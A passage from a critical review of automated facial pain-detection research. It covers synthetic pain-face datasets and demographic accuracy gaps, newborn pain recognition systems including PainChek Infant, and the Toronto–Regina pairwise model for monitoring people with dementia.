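| White | 1.0% | 3.6% | 0.690 |
| East Asian | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.708 |
| Men | 6.6% | – | 0.670 |
| Women | 2.0% | – | 0.749 |
| Aged 75–93 | 6.8% | – | 0.663 |
| Aged 20–35 | 1.2% | – | 0.729 |

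FaceReader failed to detect nearly a third of the Black faces in pain, and it failed ten times as often on pain images as on neutral ones. A monitor that skipped every frame without a detectable face would therefore be more likely to lose data when a patient was in pain, and a nurse might see only a gap in the output.

PwCT did about as well on Black faces as on White ones. With roughly 500 pain pairs per group, chance alone can shift each AUC by about 0.03 either way, but the gaps by sex and age are too large to be due to chance.

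A further experiment helps to explain these gaps. The team trained new models of the same design on SynPAIN itself, with all groups mixed, and tested them on images they had not seen. The gap between men and women almost vanished (0.723 and 0.728), so the men's pictures are not inherently harder to read. PwCT's training data is a more likely cause, since 74 of the 95 people in its Regina videos were women. The gap between young and old stayed almost as large as before (0.755 and 0.692) despite the balanced training. This suggests either that pain is harder to see in the older faces, perhaps because wrinkles resemble the creases of a grimace, or that Ideogram draws it less clearly on them.

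### Whether the images helped with real patients

The paper's most useful test uses the Regina videos, which show 47 older people living independently and 48 with severe dementia. Taati and colleagues trained PwCT on 225,834 real images, then again with the 2,895 SynPAIN pairs of older faces added, and compared the two versions on people left out of training. They report the AUC and average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all cut-offs. Guessing would give an average precision of about 0.125, because 12.5% of the test images show pain.

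| People tested | AUC, real images only | AUC, with SynPAIN | Average precision, real images only | Average precision, with SynPAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.775 | 0.778 | 0.345 | 0.369 |
| Without dementia | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| With dementia | 0.787 | 0.778 | 0.396 | 0.419 |

The overall change in AUC was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The gain in average precision was significant (p = 0.02) but small, and for people with dementia the two measures moved in opposite directions. The synthetic faces helped slightly at best, whereas an earlier attempt by the same laboratory, which copied real pain expressions onto synthetic faces, produced no improvement. The team thinks the earlier attempt failed because copying adds new faces but no new expressions.

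### Faces built from action units

A written description gives little control over how much pain a generated face shows. *Pain in 3D* (Lin, Mehraban and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from three-dimensional models of neutral faces to create 3DPain, a later set of 82,500 images of 2,500 invented people. An image generator turns each model's outline into a realistic portrait, and another program wraps the portrait's skin around the model. Software then moves the model's surface to match chosen strengths of the six PSPI facial actions, and the team renders the face from several angles and fills in hair and background. Every image therefore has a known PSPI score, and high scores can be as common as low ones.

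Lin and colleagues describe the set as balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they count 1,723 men and 777 women, and only 82 of the 2,500 people are Black.

The researchers pretrained models on 3DPain and tested them on people from the shoulder archive whom the models had not trained on. Pretraining raised the correlation between predicted and actual PSPI from 0.28 to 0.44 for a plain vision transformer and from 0.36 to 0.53 for the researchers' own transformer, but only from 0.54 to 0.55 for PwCT, a convolutional network. Pretraining on synthetic faces seems to help models that need more data catch up with one that needs less. The finished system had an AUC of 0.86 for telling pain from no pain, compared with 0.84 for Lucey and colleagues' simple 2011 classifier.

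The images vary only the six facial actions in the PSPI, so none shows the open mouth of real pain. Lin and colleagues do not report testing whether people see pain in these faces. This matters because volunteers in Dildine's study judged most of the faces they saw to be angry.

### What synthetic faces cannot establish about real patients

A synthetic face is labeled "pain" because someone typed the word or set the facial action units. The image therefore reflects how the generator has learned to depict pain, probably in large part from photographs of actors. A model that scores well on such images can recognize that depiction, but only recordings of people in real pain can show whether the depiction is accurate.

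Computer-generated faces labelled "pain" also always show an expression, whereas some BioVid volunteers showed nothing even at the strongest heat. Synthetic data includes such people only if someone adds blank faces with that label and decides how many to add. It can't provide the true proportion of residents with dementia whose pain doesn't show, which determines how much pain a camera will miss.

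The computer-generated older people in SynPAIN have grey hair and wrinkles but no dementia, stroke or Parkinson's disease, all of which can change how a face moves. Nearly all the images are front-facing portraits, and the only videos are 40 five-second clips. Software that locates facial landmarks performs worse on real people with dementia than on older people living independently, and testing it on SynPAIN would not have revealed this difference.

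Synthetic faces are better for suggesting differences in accuracy by race, sex and age than for confirming them. FaceReader's failures on Black faces in pain could come from the software, from the way Ideogram lights and draws dark skin, or from both. A few hundred real photographs, taken in the same light and balanced by skin colour, could settle the question, but few such photographs of pain exist. Prkachin and Hammal wrote in 2021 that most pain databases lacked a broad mix of race, sex, age and culture, and that all of them came from western industrial societies. Later studies of children in Guangzhou and Syria have widened the range of countries, but neither compares accuracy between ethnic groups.

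## Newborns

Hospitals prick most newborns' heels in the first days of life to collect blood for a screening test. The baby needs the prick anyway, and it hurts at a known moment, so researchers can film real pain without causing any more. This helps explain why some of the earliest work on automated pain assessment used newborns' faces.

Until the mid-1980s, many doctors doubted that newborns feel pain because they assumed the pain pathways were unfinished at birth, and surgeons operated on babies without full anaesthesia (Brahnam, Nanni and colleagues, 2019, *Neonatal pain detection in videos using the iCOPEvid dataset*). Researchers have since linked repeated pain in premature babies to slower weight gain and changes in the brain. Assessment is still patchy. According to *Artificial Intelligence Based Pain Assessment Technology in Clinical Application*, staff assessed continuous pain in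 fewer than a third of newborns, and did so daily in only 10%.

### How nurses score a newborn's pain

The Neonatal Facial Coding System (NFCS) is roughly the newborn equivalent of FACS, but it codes changes in appearance rather than which muscles move. The original system had ten items and the revised one (NFCS-R) has five. The most reliable signs of pain are a bulging brow, eyes squeezed shut and a deeper furrow between nose and lip, which Prkachin and Hammal match to the adult pain actions. *Machine-based Multimodal Pain Assessment Tool for Infants* (2016) reports that infants also make movements that FACS has no code for.

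Bedside nurses mostly use broader scales. On the Neonatal Infant Pain Scale (NIPS), the face, breathing, arms, legs and alertness each score 0 or 1, and crying scores 0, 1 or 2. A total of 0 to 2 means no pain, 3 or 4 means moderate pain, and 5 to 7 means severe pain. A baby who grimaces (1), cries hard (2), breathes unevenly (1) and kicks (1) scores 5.

The face supplies only one of the seven points. A baby who only grimaces scores 1, which counts as no pain, while a baby who cries hard and thrashes with both arms and legs scores at least 4 regardless of its expression. A program that analyzes only the face must therefore predict a total that mostly reflects other signs.

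Two nurses who scored newborns in Tampa, Florida, agreed well, with a kappa of 0.85 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). *PANDIA*, a 2026 paper on newborn pain software, gives a range of 0.42 to 0.68 for scales of this kind. But agreement between nurses is not evidence that their scores are right. Researchers can check an adult observational scale against the ratings of patients who can speak, but newborns cannot rate their own pain or recall it later.

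Because newborns cannot report their pain, developers use either the procedure the baby underwent or a nurse's score as a substitute label. About thirty newborn scales exist, and Brahnam and Nanni's team found no consensus on which kind of sign is best. Brain recordings may provide another comparison, though they are also a substitute that cannot be checked against self-report. Jones, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues (2018), in *EEG, behavioural and physiological recordings following a painful procedure in human neonates*, published the brain activity, facial responses and clinical scores of 112 newborns during a heel prick.

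### The recordings

Most published systems use data from either a hospital in Springfield, Missouri, which supplied the COPE photographs and the iCOPEvid videos, or Tampa General Hospital, which supplied the University of South Florida's collection.

| Collection | Infants | Material | Label | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE | 26, healthy | 200 photographs (204 in later papers) | What was done to the baby | On request from Sheryl Brahnam |
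| iCOPEvid | 49, healthy | 234 clips of 20 seconds | What was done to the baby | Free, by email to Brahnam |
| South Florida (USF-MNPAD-I) | 58, in intensive care | Video, sound, vital signs, brain activity | Nurses' scores | Free, case by case, with a signed agreement |

*Machine recognition and representation of neonatal facial displays of acute pain* (Brahnam, Chuang and colleagues, 2005) describes COPE, a set of photographs of 13 boys and 13 girls, all white and between 18 hours and 3 days old. A nurse moved each baby to another crib and wrapped it up, then puffed air on its nose, rubbed its heel with cotton soaked in alcohol, and finally pricked the heel. The puff makes a baby squeeze its eyes shut, and the move sometimes makes it cry, so both produce faces that resemble pain. The set has 60 pictures of pain, 63 of rest, 36 of the heel rub, 23 of the air puff and 18 of crying after the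 move.

The iCOPEvid videos are closer to ordinary nursery life. Only 16 of the 49 babies were wrapped up, so the other 33 could put their fists and feet in front of their faces. Two investigators picked resting clips that looked as much like pain as possible, including yawns and crying. The dataset has 49 clips of pain, one per baby, and 185 clips without pain.

*Multimodal Assessment of Neonatal Pain Using Computer Vision*, from the University of South Florida, describes recordings of babies in intensive care in Tampa, many of them premature. The babies were recorded at rest and during heel pricks and vaccinations, and two trained nurses labeled the recordings. A smaller part of the dataset covers babies after surgery. The number of infants varies from paper to paper because published studies use different subsets.

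The online *pain database list* includes 142 YouTube videos of infants being vaccinated in their first year, available to researchers on request from Denise Harrison in Ottawa. A University of Nottingham team is assembling a larger newborn dataset, the *Acute Pain in Neonates Database*, because they say a shortage of representative training data has held back clinical use.

### What 88% meant

Brahnam and Chuang's team rotated each photograph by hand to level the eyes, shrank it to 100 by 120 pixels and removed the colour. They then reduced the 12,000 grey values to 70 numbers and trained support vector machines on them. The best machine overall correctly classified 88% of the pictures as pain or not pain.

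The team split the photographs into ten parts at random, so nearly every baby in a test set also appeared in the training set. The classes were also uneven, so the last column below gives the accuracy of a program that always chooses the more common label, calculated from the numbers of photographs.

| Pain against | Accuracy | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 94.6% | 51% |
| Friction | 93.0% | 63% |
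| Air puff | 83.3% | 72% |
| Crying after a move | 80.0% | 77% |
| All four together | 88.0% | 70% |

The system was good at telling a baby in pain from one at rest, which a nurse can usually do anyway. It distinguished pain from other crying barely better than always giving the same answer would. That distinction matters most on a ward, but the estimate is very rough because there were only 18 crying pictures.

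The team soon tested unfamiliar babies as well. In *SVM classification of neonatal facial images of pain* (Brahnam, Chuang and colleagues, 2006), the best score on an unseen sample was 82.35%. They consider the original test suitable for intensive care, where a baby stays long enough for a system to learn its face, and the test on unfamiliar babies suitable for short stays. This is reasonable, but in intensive care someone would first have to photograph each new patient in pain and label the pictures. The group's neural network reached 90.20% on unseen pictures in *Machine assessment of neonatal facial expressions of acute pain* (2007). All of these scores come from the same 26 babies.

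The video study used a harder and cleaner test, dividing the clips into ten groups and keeping each baby's clips in one group. The best system combined many classifiers trained on skin texture and reached an AUC of 0.80. The strongest combinations stayed near 0.70 on single frames, so averaging over a whole clip helped considerably. The 0.80 is probably slightly too high, because the team compared many combinations on the same ten groups.

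In the same study, 185 students rated all the clips without sound, with an AUC of 0.67. None had training in assessing newborns, although most had looked after an infant. They did worst at telling the heel prick from the alcohol rub, with an AUC of 0.60. The rub was vigorous and lasted a minute, and Brahnam's team suggest that it may have hurt some of the babies. If so, some of the "no pain" labels are wrong, and a program that correctly detected pain in those clips would be scored as wrong.

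The students and the programs both rated a few babies poorly. For one baby in pain, the students were correct 8% of the time and the best program 14% of the time.

### Motion and neural networks in Tampa

Ghada Zamzmi and colleagues at the University of South Florida built a program that estimated how far each patch of the face moved between frames, used this to calculate how much the skin stretched, and classified the pattern as pain or no pain. It was 96% accurate on ten infants. Brahnam and Nanni's team object that ten infants is a very small sample and that the pain-free examples may have been easy to distinguish from pain.

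Zamzmi's group then used networks already trained on other images (*Neonatal Pain Expression Recognition Using Transfer Learning*, 2018). Salekin, Zamzmi and colleagues combined the face and body in one network, followed by an LSTM (*Multi-Channel Neural Network for Assessing Neonatal Pain from Videos*, 2019). They used ten-second clips of 31 babies, labeled with nurses' NIPS scores, and tested on one baby at a time after training on the other 30.

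| System | Input | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion with a simple classifier | Body, clips | 84.6% | 0.77 |
| Face geometry with an SVM | Face, clips | 88.3% | 0.82 |
| Face texture over time with an SVM | Face, clips | 88.9% | 0.89 |
| Zamzmi's ResNet50 | Face, frames | 85.8% | 0.84 |
| Zamzmi's VGG-16 | Face, frames | 89.5% | 0.89 |
| Salekin's network | Face and body, clips | 92.5% | 0.90 |

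The newest system has the highest AUC, but it beats the texture method by only 0.01. With one example per baby, the formula Lucey and colleagues used gives a margin of error of about 0.05. Part of any gain from adding the body also comes from how pain was labelled, because NIPS awards points for moving the arms and legs. Salekin's network has a more practical advantage, since it needs only a box around the face and another around the body, while earlier face systems depended on facial landmarks, which software often misplaces on newborns.

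### Pain after surgery

Unlike a heel prick, which takes seconds, an operation can cause pain for days, and a nurse cannot watch a baby all that time. In *First Investigation Into the Use of Deep Learning for Continuous Assessment*, Salekin, Zamzmi and colleagues (2020) filmed nine babies before major surgery and for up to three hours afterwards. Nurses scored them on N-PASS (Neonatal Pain, Agitation and Sedation Scale), which runs from −10 for deep sedation to +10 for severe pain, but the scores in the recordings ranged only from 0 to 7.

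Nine surgical babies were too few to train a network to recognize a face in pain, so the team also trained the image part on 36 babies filmed during procedures and on the COPE photographs. They used only the surgical babies to train the part that follows changes over time. This approach assumes that pain from surgery and pain from procedures produce similar facial expressions but unfold differently.

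On babies left out of training, the complete system's score differed from the nurses' by 1.56 points on average. Based on the published score counts, always answering 4 would give an average error of 2.24, so the system had learned something, but its error was large on a range of seven points. Single images were much less informative. When networks had to output 0 for no pain and 1 for pain from one image, the best had a mean squared error of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

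By 2021 the group had added body movement and crying and was working with 45 newborns, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment of Postoperative Pain*. Sound helps when the face is out of view and seems to help in general. Adding sound to video cut the error of *AVPENet*, a 2026 model for newborns and adults, by 28%, and its mean error for newborns was 0.94 on a 0 to 10 scale.

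### Another hospital's babies

Nearly all of these results come from models trained and tested in one hospital. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025) describes an exception, a small network trained only on newborns that performed well on its original dataset but poorly on a second newborn dataset.

Salekin's surgery paper contains a further hint. Networks tuned on the Missouri photographs had a squared error of 0.43, against 0.19 for those tuned on Tampa babies during procedures. But the paper does not make clear which babies each network was tested on, and the 0.19 comes from a random split that may have put the same baby in both the training and test sets.

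A fair test across the two hospitals would have the same label mismatch as one between BioVid and the shoulder archive. In Missouri, a calm face just after the prick is labeled as pain, but in Tampa the same baby would score low on NIPS and be labeled pain-free.

The best recent evidence from more than one hospital is about detecting newborns' faces. *NeoLoc-68* (Bin-Obaid, Cobo et al., 2026) used videos of 113 babies from hospitals in Oxford and Exeter, filmed during a heel prick and during a harmless stimulus. Its detector, trained on more than 30,000 images from public datasets, mostly of adults, found no face in 5.3% of the newborn test frames. The existing detectors it was compared with failed more often. Further training on 557 newborn frames reduced its failure rate to 1.8%.

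Placing the landmarks accurately was harder. Even after the extra training, 22.3% of the newborn faces had errors above the limit for a usable result, compared with 12.5% of the public pictures before that training. Grooby, Sitaula and colleagues had also improved on existing detectors by retraining on newborns in *Neonatal Face and Facial Landmark Detection from Video Recordings* (2023), and *InfantFace* (2026) presents a detector for the same hospital conditions. Local retraining helps, but each new hospital would need staff to mark faces by hand, and in Oxford one researcher placed over 76,000 points.

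Larger studies are appearing, but a larger sample doesn't make up for a lack of variety. *Video-Based versus On-Site Neonatal Pain Assessment in Neonatal Intensive Care Units* covers 598 newborns and ten kinds of procedure, from injections to tape removal, at one children's hospital in eastern China. Acikgoz, Yigit and Celik (2026), in *Evaluation of Pain in Infants of the First 100 Days of Age*, used N-PASS and a sample of 1,000 infants to develop an application that gives a pain score directly.

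### What hides pain and what imitates it

Babies in intensive care often have tape, a mask or a tube on their faces. *The Influence of Postmenstrual Age and Neurological Impairments*, a 2025 review of 204 babies' records, found that only 46% were breathing room air without help when staff assessed their pain. Researchers often leave such patients out. *Contextual factors associated with neonatal pain responses*, a 2025 study of 209 newborns, excluded those with covered faces or breathing tubes and those who were sedated, in a coma or critically ill. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of how babies respond, but a camera system validated on the remaining babies would be untested on the sickest.

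A baby's position can also hide its face. Some of the Tampa babies lay on their fronts, and a baby on its side shows only half its face. The Oxford team had to drop the profile pictures from two of their public collections because these had fewer than the 68 facial points the model needs. Pain can make a baby jerk its head during the prick, which blurs the picture.

*Harnessing the Power of Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* (2019) proposes analysing the cry instead, which works whether or not the face is visible. A breathing tube silences the cry, however, so this method may work least well for the babies with the most equipment on their faces. *Exploring Remote Photoplethysmography for Neonatal Pain Detection from Facial Videos* (2026) measures the pulse from tiny colour changes in the skin, which requires visible skin but no facial expression.

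The obvious test for a newborn system is whether it mistakes hunger for pain, but the main datasets contain barely any data on hunger. The Missouri babies were photographed between 45 minutes and 5 hours after their last feed, and none of the labels refers to hunger. The Tampa cry study lists hunger as future work. High accuracy at telling pain from rest is weak evidence of how often a system would raise false alarms for babies who are hungry, cold or overtired. Measuring that would require filming such babies as carefully as babies having blood taken.

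A face model can also miss pain in babies who show little of it. Very premature babies respond more weakly, so the Premature Infant Pain Profile (PIPP), another bedside scale, adds points for being born early. A face model makes no such correction unless someone builds it in, and it has few very premature babies to learn from. The COPE babies were healthy and from uncomplicated births, the Tampa babies filmed during procedures were born at 30 weeks or later, and the Oxford and Exeter babies had reached at least 33 weeks. *Automatic Infants’ Pain Assessment by Dynamic Facial Representation* examined the effects of gestational age, sex, race and side views, but it included only 31 infants, so each subgroup is tiny.

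The surgical recordings contain no N-PASS score below 0, so the network had no examples of babies whom nurses had rated as sedated. Because sedation removes the facial signs of pain, the network would probably score a sedated baby as free of pain, whether or not the baby was in pain.

Newborns sleep 14 to 17 hours a day and move little while asleep, but their faces often still react to pain. This is one of the better arguments for watching the face rather than the body.

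### PainChek Infant

The only infant system here that parents and clinicians can use on a phone is PainChek Infant, from the company behind PainChek, the phone app used in nursing homes. It is not meant for newborns. The company trained and tested it on infants from 1 to 12 months old, according to PainChek's *Why is this app only for babies aged 1-12 months?*

The user points the camera at the baby for three seconds, and the app checks for six action units: lowered brows (AU4), a wrinkled nose (AU9), lip corners pulled down (AU15), a stretched mouth (AU20), parted lips (AU25) and closed eyes (AU43). Each one adds a point, and a score of 2 or more out of 6 counts as pain. A baby asleep with its mouth slightly open would therefore be scored as in pain, because its lips are parted and its eyes are closed.

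*Assessing procedural pain in infants* (2021) reports a validation of the app on 40 infants, picked at random from a library of vaccination videos filmed in Prishtina, Kosovo. The infants were between 2 and 7 months old and all white. Two experienced children's nurses and two nursing students scored ten-second clips with the app, the NFCS-R and a line scale. The app's scores correlated with those from the other two methods at 0.82 to 0.88.

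*The Clinical Suitability of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Pain Assessment Tool* (Hughes, Chivers and Hoti, 2023) used the same recordings to set the cut-off. The AUC was 0.96. With a score of 2 or more counted as pain, the app caught 91% of the pain clips and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others, with small differences between its two scanning modes.

These results are strong, but the comparison was easy. The painless clips showed babies in a parent's arms before anyone had begun to prepare them, and the painful ones showed the ten seconds after the needle went in. Hughes and colleagues left out the clips in which someone held and swabbed the baby's arm. Including them would have tested whether the app can distinguish restraint from pain. They also used the same clips to choose the cut-off and to measure its accuracy.

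Even in the calm clips, the app found at least one of its six signs 41% of the time. The 228 scores in the main analysis come from only 40 babies, so the published margin of error is too narrow. Hughes and Hoti also helped create the original PainChek, and nobody independent of the company has yet repeated the study in another country.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that hunger and restraint can cause facial expressions similar to those of pain, and advise using the app when a source of pain is known or suspected. This sensible advice limits the app to assessing how a baby is coping with a needle or an operation, rather than detecting pain, and leaves much of the judgment to the adult using it.

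*Parental Assessment of Postsurgical Pain in Infants at Home* describes how, in 2023, parents in Prishtina scored their sons' pain at home for up to three days after circumcision. Parents scored when they suspected pain, then again 30 and 60 minutes after trying to relieve it. Each family used either the app or a line scale, so the two methods were not compared on the same babies, and no nurse was there to score the babies independently. In Australia, the version of the app sold to parents falls outside medical device regulation because the company presents it as support for everyday care.

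## Older adults with dementia: the Toronto and Regina system

People with advanced dementia still react to pain with their faces after they lose the ability to say where it hurts. Miriam Kunz and colleagues used FACS to code the expressions of patients whose dementia kept them from giving valid pain ratings. Prkachin and Hammal report that these patients reacted to pain more strongly than the comparison group. Age alone seems to make little difference. In *Age Differences in Thermal Pain Responses*, Shackleton, Castillo and colleagues (2023) applied heat to younger and older adults in the same experiment and found similar verbal and non-verbal responses, contrary to the common belief that older people are more stoical.

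Taati and colleagues warn that the system may misclassify residents who have had a stroke or who have Parkinson's disease or Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial muscles.

The main argument for using a camera is that care staff lack the time to watch patients, more than the skill to recognize pain. Kunz, Seuss and colleagues (2017) write in *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* that an ideal observer would be well trained and would watch the patient continuously, which no care service can realistically provide. Laboratories in Toronto and Regina have spent years developing a system to monitor patients this way. Unlike PainChek, a phone app used in nursing homes, it runs without an operator.

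### The Regina recordings

The University of Regina filmed 102 older adults, with and without dementia. Each person first lay at rest on a bed. A physiotherapist then helped them through a series of movements meant to reveal painful areas, while three synchronized cameras recorded the face from the front and both sides.

Trained coders scored the videos of 95 of these people. They gave each frame a PSPI value and used PACSLAC-II, a 31-item version of the PACSLAC checklist that covers body movements and sounds as well as the face. Forty-seven of the people lived independently and were 75.5 years old on average. The other 48 had severe dementia, lived in long-term care and averaged 82.5 years. The two groups differ in age and surroundings as well as in dementia, so any of these could explain a gap in accuracy between them.

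A second coder also scored 25 of the people. The two coders' PSPI values correlated at 0.91 in both groups, which is a useful upper limit for any software. Strong expressions were rare. For every 1,000 frames that scored below 2, the dementia group had about 8 that scored above 5, compared with 18 in the shoulder archive.

For ethical reasons, the recordings are not public, so other laboratories cannot train on them or rerun the tests. The team has, however, released its trained model.

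### Software that misplaces the features of a face

Before measuring pain, the team tested whether standard face software worked on people with dementia. Taati, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations*, showed that programs for locating facial landmarks were less accurate on front views of people with dementia than on those of other older adults. Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, extended the test to seven programs and to side views.

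The researchers chose 86 of the Regina participants with good-quality images, 42 of them with dementia, and used eight front views of each. Seven came from the physiotherapy session and covered different levels of pain, and one showed the person at rest. People marked 68 landmarks on every image by hand. A program succeeded on an image if its average error in placing the landmarks was within 5% of the diagonal of the face.

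All seven programs did worse on the people with dementia, by 8 to 22 percentage points. Their average success rate was 80% for people without dementia and 64% for people with it. Asgarian and colleagues then retrained four of the programs on the Regina images, always testing on a person left out of the training.

| Program | As supplied: no dementia | As supplied: dementia | Retrained: no dementia | Retrained: dementia |
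|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 81.5% | 61.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% |
| AAM | 87.8% | 71.7% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| CLNF | 71.9% | 63.4% | 87.8% | 75.9% |
| CFSS | 80.1% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 36.9% |

CFSS probably got worse because the Regina set is far smaller than the data its developers had used. Asgarian and colleagues conclude that retraining helps both groups but cannot reduce the gap. That seems too pessimistic for FAN, a neural network whose failure rate fell from 38% to 10% for people with dementia and from 18% to 4% for the others, which narrowed the gap from 20 points to 6. They have a point, though, because FAN still failed more than twice as often on people with dementia. Adding photographs from the internet or frames from the shoulder archive to the training images left a significant gap in nearly every combination they tried.

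The gap was unfortunately wider around the mouth, eyes and nose, where most pain-related actions occur, than at the brows and jaw. Even the best program failed on most side views, succeeding on 45% of those of people without dementia and 37% of those of people with it. Side views do contain enough information to judge pain, since trained human coders in *Pain Expressions in Dementia* judged it reliably from both the side and the front.

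### Why action-unit detectors also failed

Programs that detect action units did badly on older people whether or not they had dementia. In *Unobtrusive Pain Monitoring in Older Adults with Dementia*, Rezaei, Moturu and colleagues (2021) ran the free detector OpenFace on the Regina videos and calculated PSPI scores from its output. These scores correlated with the human coding at only 0.18 in each group. They also tried the commercial program FaceReader but left it out of their comparison because it performed so poorly.

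*Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* compared FaceReader's coding of real pain expressions with hand coding. Agreement was poor to moderate, though better for younger faces and for the facial actions that signal pain. Agreement had been satisfactory in earlier checks, but those used young actors posing emotions other than pain.

The faces in the training data also belong mostly to young, healthy people. Wrinkles and thinner, less elastic skin change how the same muscle action looks on an older face. The Regina footage also has uneven lighting and shows people lying down or sitting up. A detector trained on few such faces is unlikely to recognize a faint, real expression of pain.

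### Comparing a person with themselves

Rezaei and colleagues therefore trained a model on the target group directly, and designed it around what human coders do, which is to get used to a person's resting face and look for changes. The system works as follows:

1. **Find a usable face.** One program locates the face and FAN marks 68 landmarks. A small classifier, trained on 1,740 frames that people had labelled as front view or not, then discards side views. About 65% of the Regina frames survived this step.
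2. **Standardize it.** The software warps the face into an upright front view and evens out the contrast.
3. **Pair it.** The network receives two frames of the same person, a target frame to be scored and a reference frame. Its first layer processes each frame separately, then subtracts one result from the other, so that the later layers work only on the difference.
4. **Estimate the change.** The network predicts how much higher the PSPI is in the target than in the reference, and the program adds the reference frame's known PSPI.
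5. **Repeat.** The program does this with five different reference frames and averages the answers.

Human coders scored every reference frame in the tests at a PSPI of 0. In a nursing home, the reference would be a picture taken at rest, for example on the day a resident moves in. If the resident was in pain that day, the system would understate their pain from then on. For example, if their true PSPI was 3 in the reference picture and is 5 today, the network would correctly estimate a change of 2, and the program would report 2 instead of 5.

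Pairing frames also produces many more training examples from a small dataset. Each participant has about 1,700 usable frames, which can form some 1.4 million pairs. The pairs overlap heavily and add no new faces, but they give the network many examples of how one face changes. A sequence model has far fewer training examples than frames, because each example uses a whole run of frames.

To check that the network uses the reference picture, the team trained it with reference pictures of other people chosen at random. The correlation with human coding in the dementia group fell from 0.48 to 0.32.

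The network has 39 outputs because it also learns to estimate individual action units and the facial items of PACSLAC-II. These extra tasks seem to stop it from memorizing the training faces. Without them, it fitted the training data better and the test data worse.

### Contrastive training

Rezaei and colleagues added a second training goal to keep the network from responding to pictures that are not proper faces. They flipped and warped real frames until the frames no longer resembled an upright face, and trained the network to treat the real and distorted pictures differently.

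The last layer turns a list of 200 features, f, into each output by multiplying it with a list of weights, w:

output = f · w = |f| × |w| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two lists if we picture them as arrows. If f has length 10 and w has length 1, a cosine of 0.5 gives an output of 5, and a cosine of 0 gives an output of 0. The added penalty is

|cos θ| for the distorted picture − |cos θ| for the real picture,

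averaged over all 39 outputs. Training makes this number as small as possible. A network with cosines of 0.4 for the distorted picture and 0.3 for the real one has a penalty of 0.1. If training moves them to 0.05 and 0.5, the penalty is −0.45, and the distorted picture now produces almost no output. The team multiplied the penalty by 0.05 and added it to the ordinary squared error, so accuracy on real faces remained the main goal.

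Contrastive training raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.48 for people with dementia, left it at 0.58 for the other older adults, and lowered it from 0.71 to 0.69 on the shoulder archive. The dementia group had only 48 people, so part of its gain may be due to chance.

### Results on people left out of training

Rezaei and colleagues divided the participants into five groups and tested on each in turn, so nobody appeared in both training and test data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and human-coded PSPI for the Regina videos, first for single frames and then for 20-second windows, using the highest score in each window.

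| System | Dementia, frame | Dementia, 20 s | No dementia, frame | No dementia, 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| CNN with LSTM | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| AFAR | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| AFAR, average face subtracted | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Pairwise | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Pairwise, contrastive | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Second human coder | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

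AFAR is the fairest comparison for the pairwise model because it is an action-unit network of similar size and design that the team retrained on the same data. Most of the pairwise model's lead therefore probably comes from the pairing. Subtracting each person's average face, a simpler form of the same idea, also improved AFAR's results, but barely for people with dementia.

The CNN with an LSTM is a copy of a system that Rodriguez and colleagues built for the shoulder archive. They reported a correlation of 0.78 there, but Rezaei's team could reach only 0.48 and attributes the difference to the original test set, which Rodriguez's group had balanced to contain more pain than real footage does.

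For people with dementia, the best model does poorly on single frames but quite well on 20-second windows, where its correlation is higher than for the healthy group. Stronger expressions of pain in dementia could explain the reversal, but nobody has tested this.

To turn scores into alarms, the team counted an estimate of 2 or more as pain. They took this cut-off from the full shoulder study, in which PSPI correlated at about 0.65 with observers' ratings but only about 0.33 with patients' own. Cut-offs based on patients' ratings ranged from 1 to 7, while those based on observers' ratings were 2 in seven of the eight tests in which patients moved their own arms. The cut-off therefore reflects when an observer would see pain in someone with a sore shoulder, and observers tend to underestimate pain.

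With this cut-off, the F1 score for single frames was 0.30 for people with dementia and 0.48 for those without. In a later paper, Taati and colleagues count 12.5% of the Regina frames as showing pain. If that share holds for both groups, a program that called every frame "pain" would have an F1 of 0.22, not far below 0.30. For 20-second windows, the F1 rose to 0.63 with dementia and 0.75 without, but longer windows are also more likely to contain some pain, which makes a high F1 easier to get. For people without dementia, OpenFace's F1 also rose with the longer windows, from 0.23 to 0.59, while its correlation with the human coding fell.

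The system's best-known results are single-frame AUCs of 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for those without, which Prkachin and Hammal cite as support for the feasibility of automatic detection. When the Toronto laboratory retrained the model for its work on SynPAIN, it got 0.787 and 0.763. The lower figures are the safer guide because the gap is too large to ignore, although the SynPAIN paper describes the retrained model as replicating the original performance and the two test sets differed slightly in size.

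### What the cross-database test tested

A nursing home that bought the system would use it in a place and with cameras that were not in the training data. To address this, Rezaei and colleagues ran what they call a cross-dataset test. Their network has three PSPI outputs, one each for the Regina dementia group, the Regina comparison group and the shoulder archive. They trained each output only on its own group's labels, then used every output to score every group.

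| People scored | Dementia output | Comparison output | Shoulder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regina, dementia | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Regina, no dementia | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Shoulder archive | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Performance depended heavily on which people were being scored and hardly at all on which output the team used. Even the output trained on dementia labels did much better on shoulder patients, which supports the team's view that the Regina videos are harder.

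The shoulder output's score of 0.48 on people with dementia is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a new nursing home. The three outputs share all the earlier layers of the network, which had trained on all three groups, including other people with dementia filmed in the same way. A real cross-database test would involve training on the shoulder archive alone and testing on Regina, or training on Regina and testing on residents filmed elsewhere.

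### A camera that watches all day

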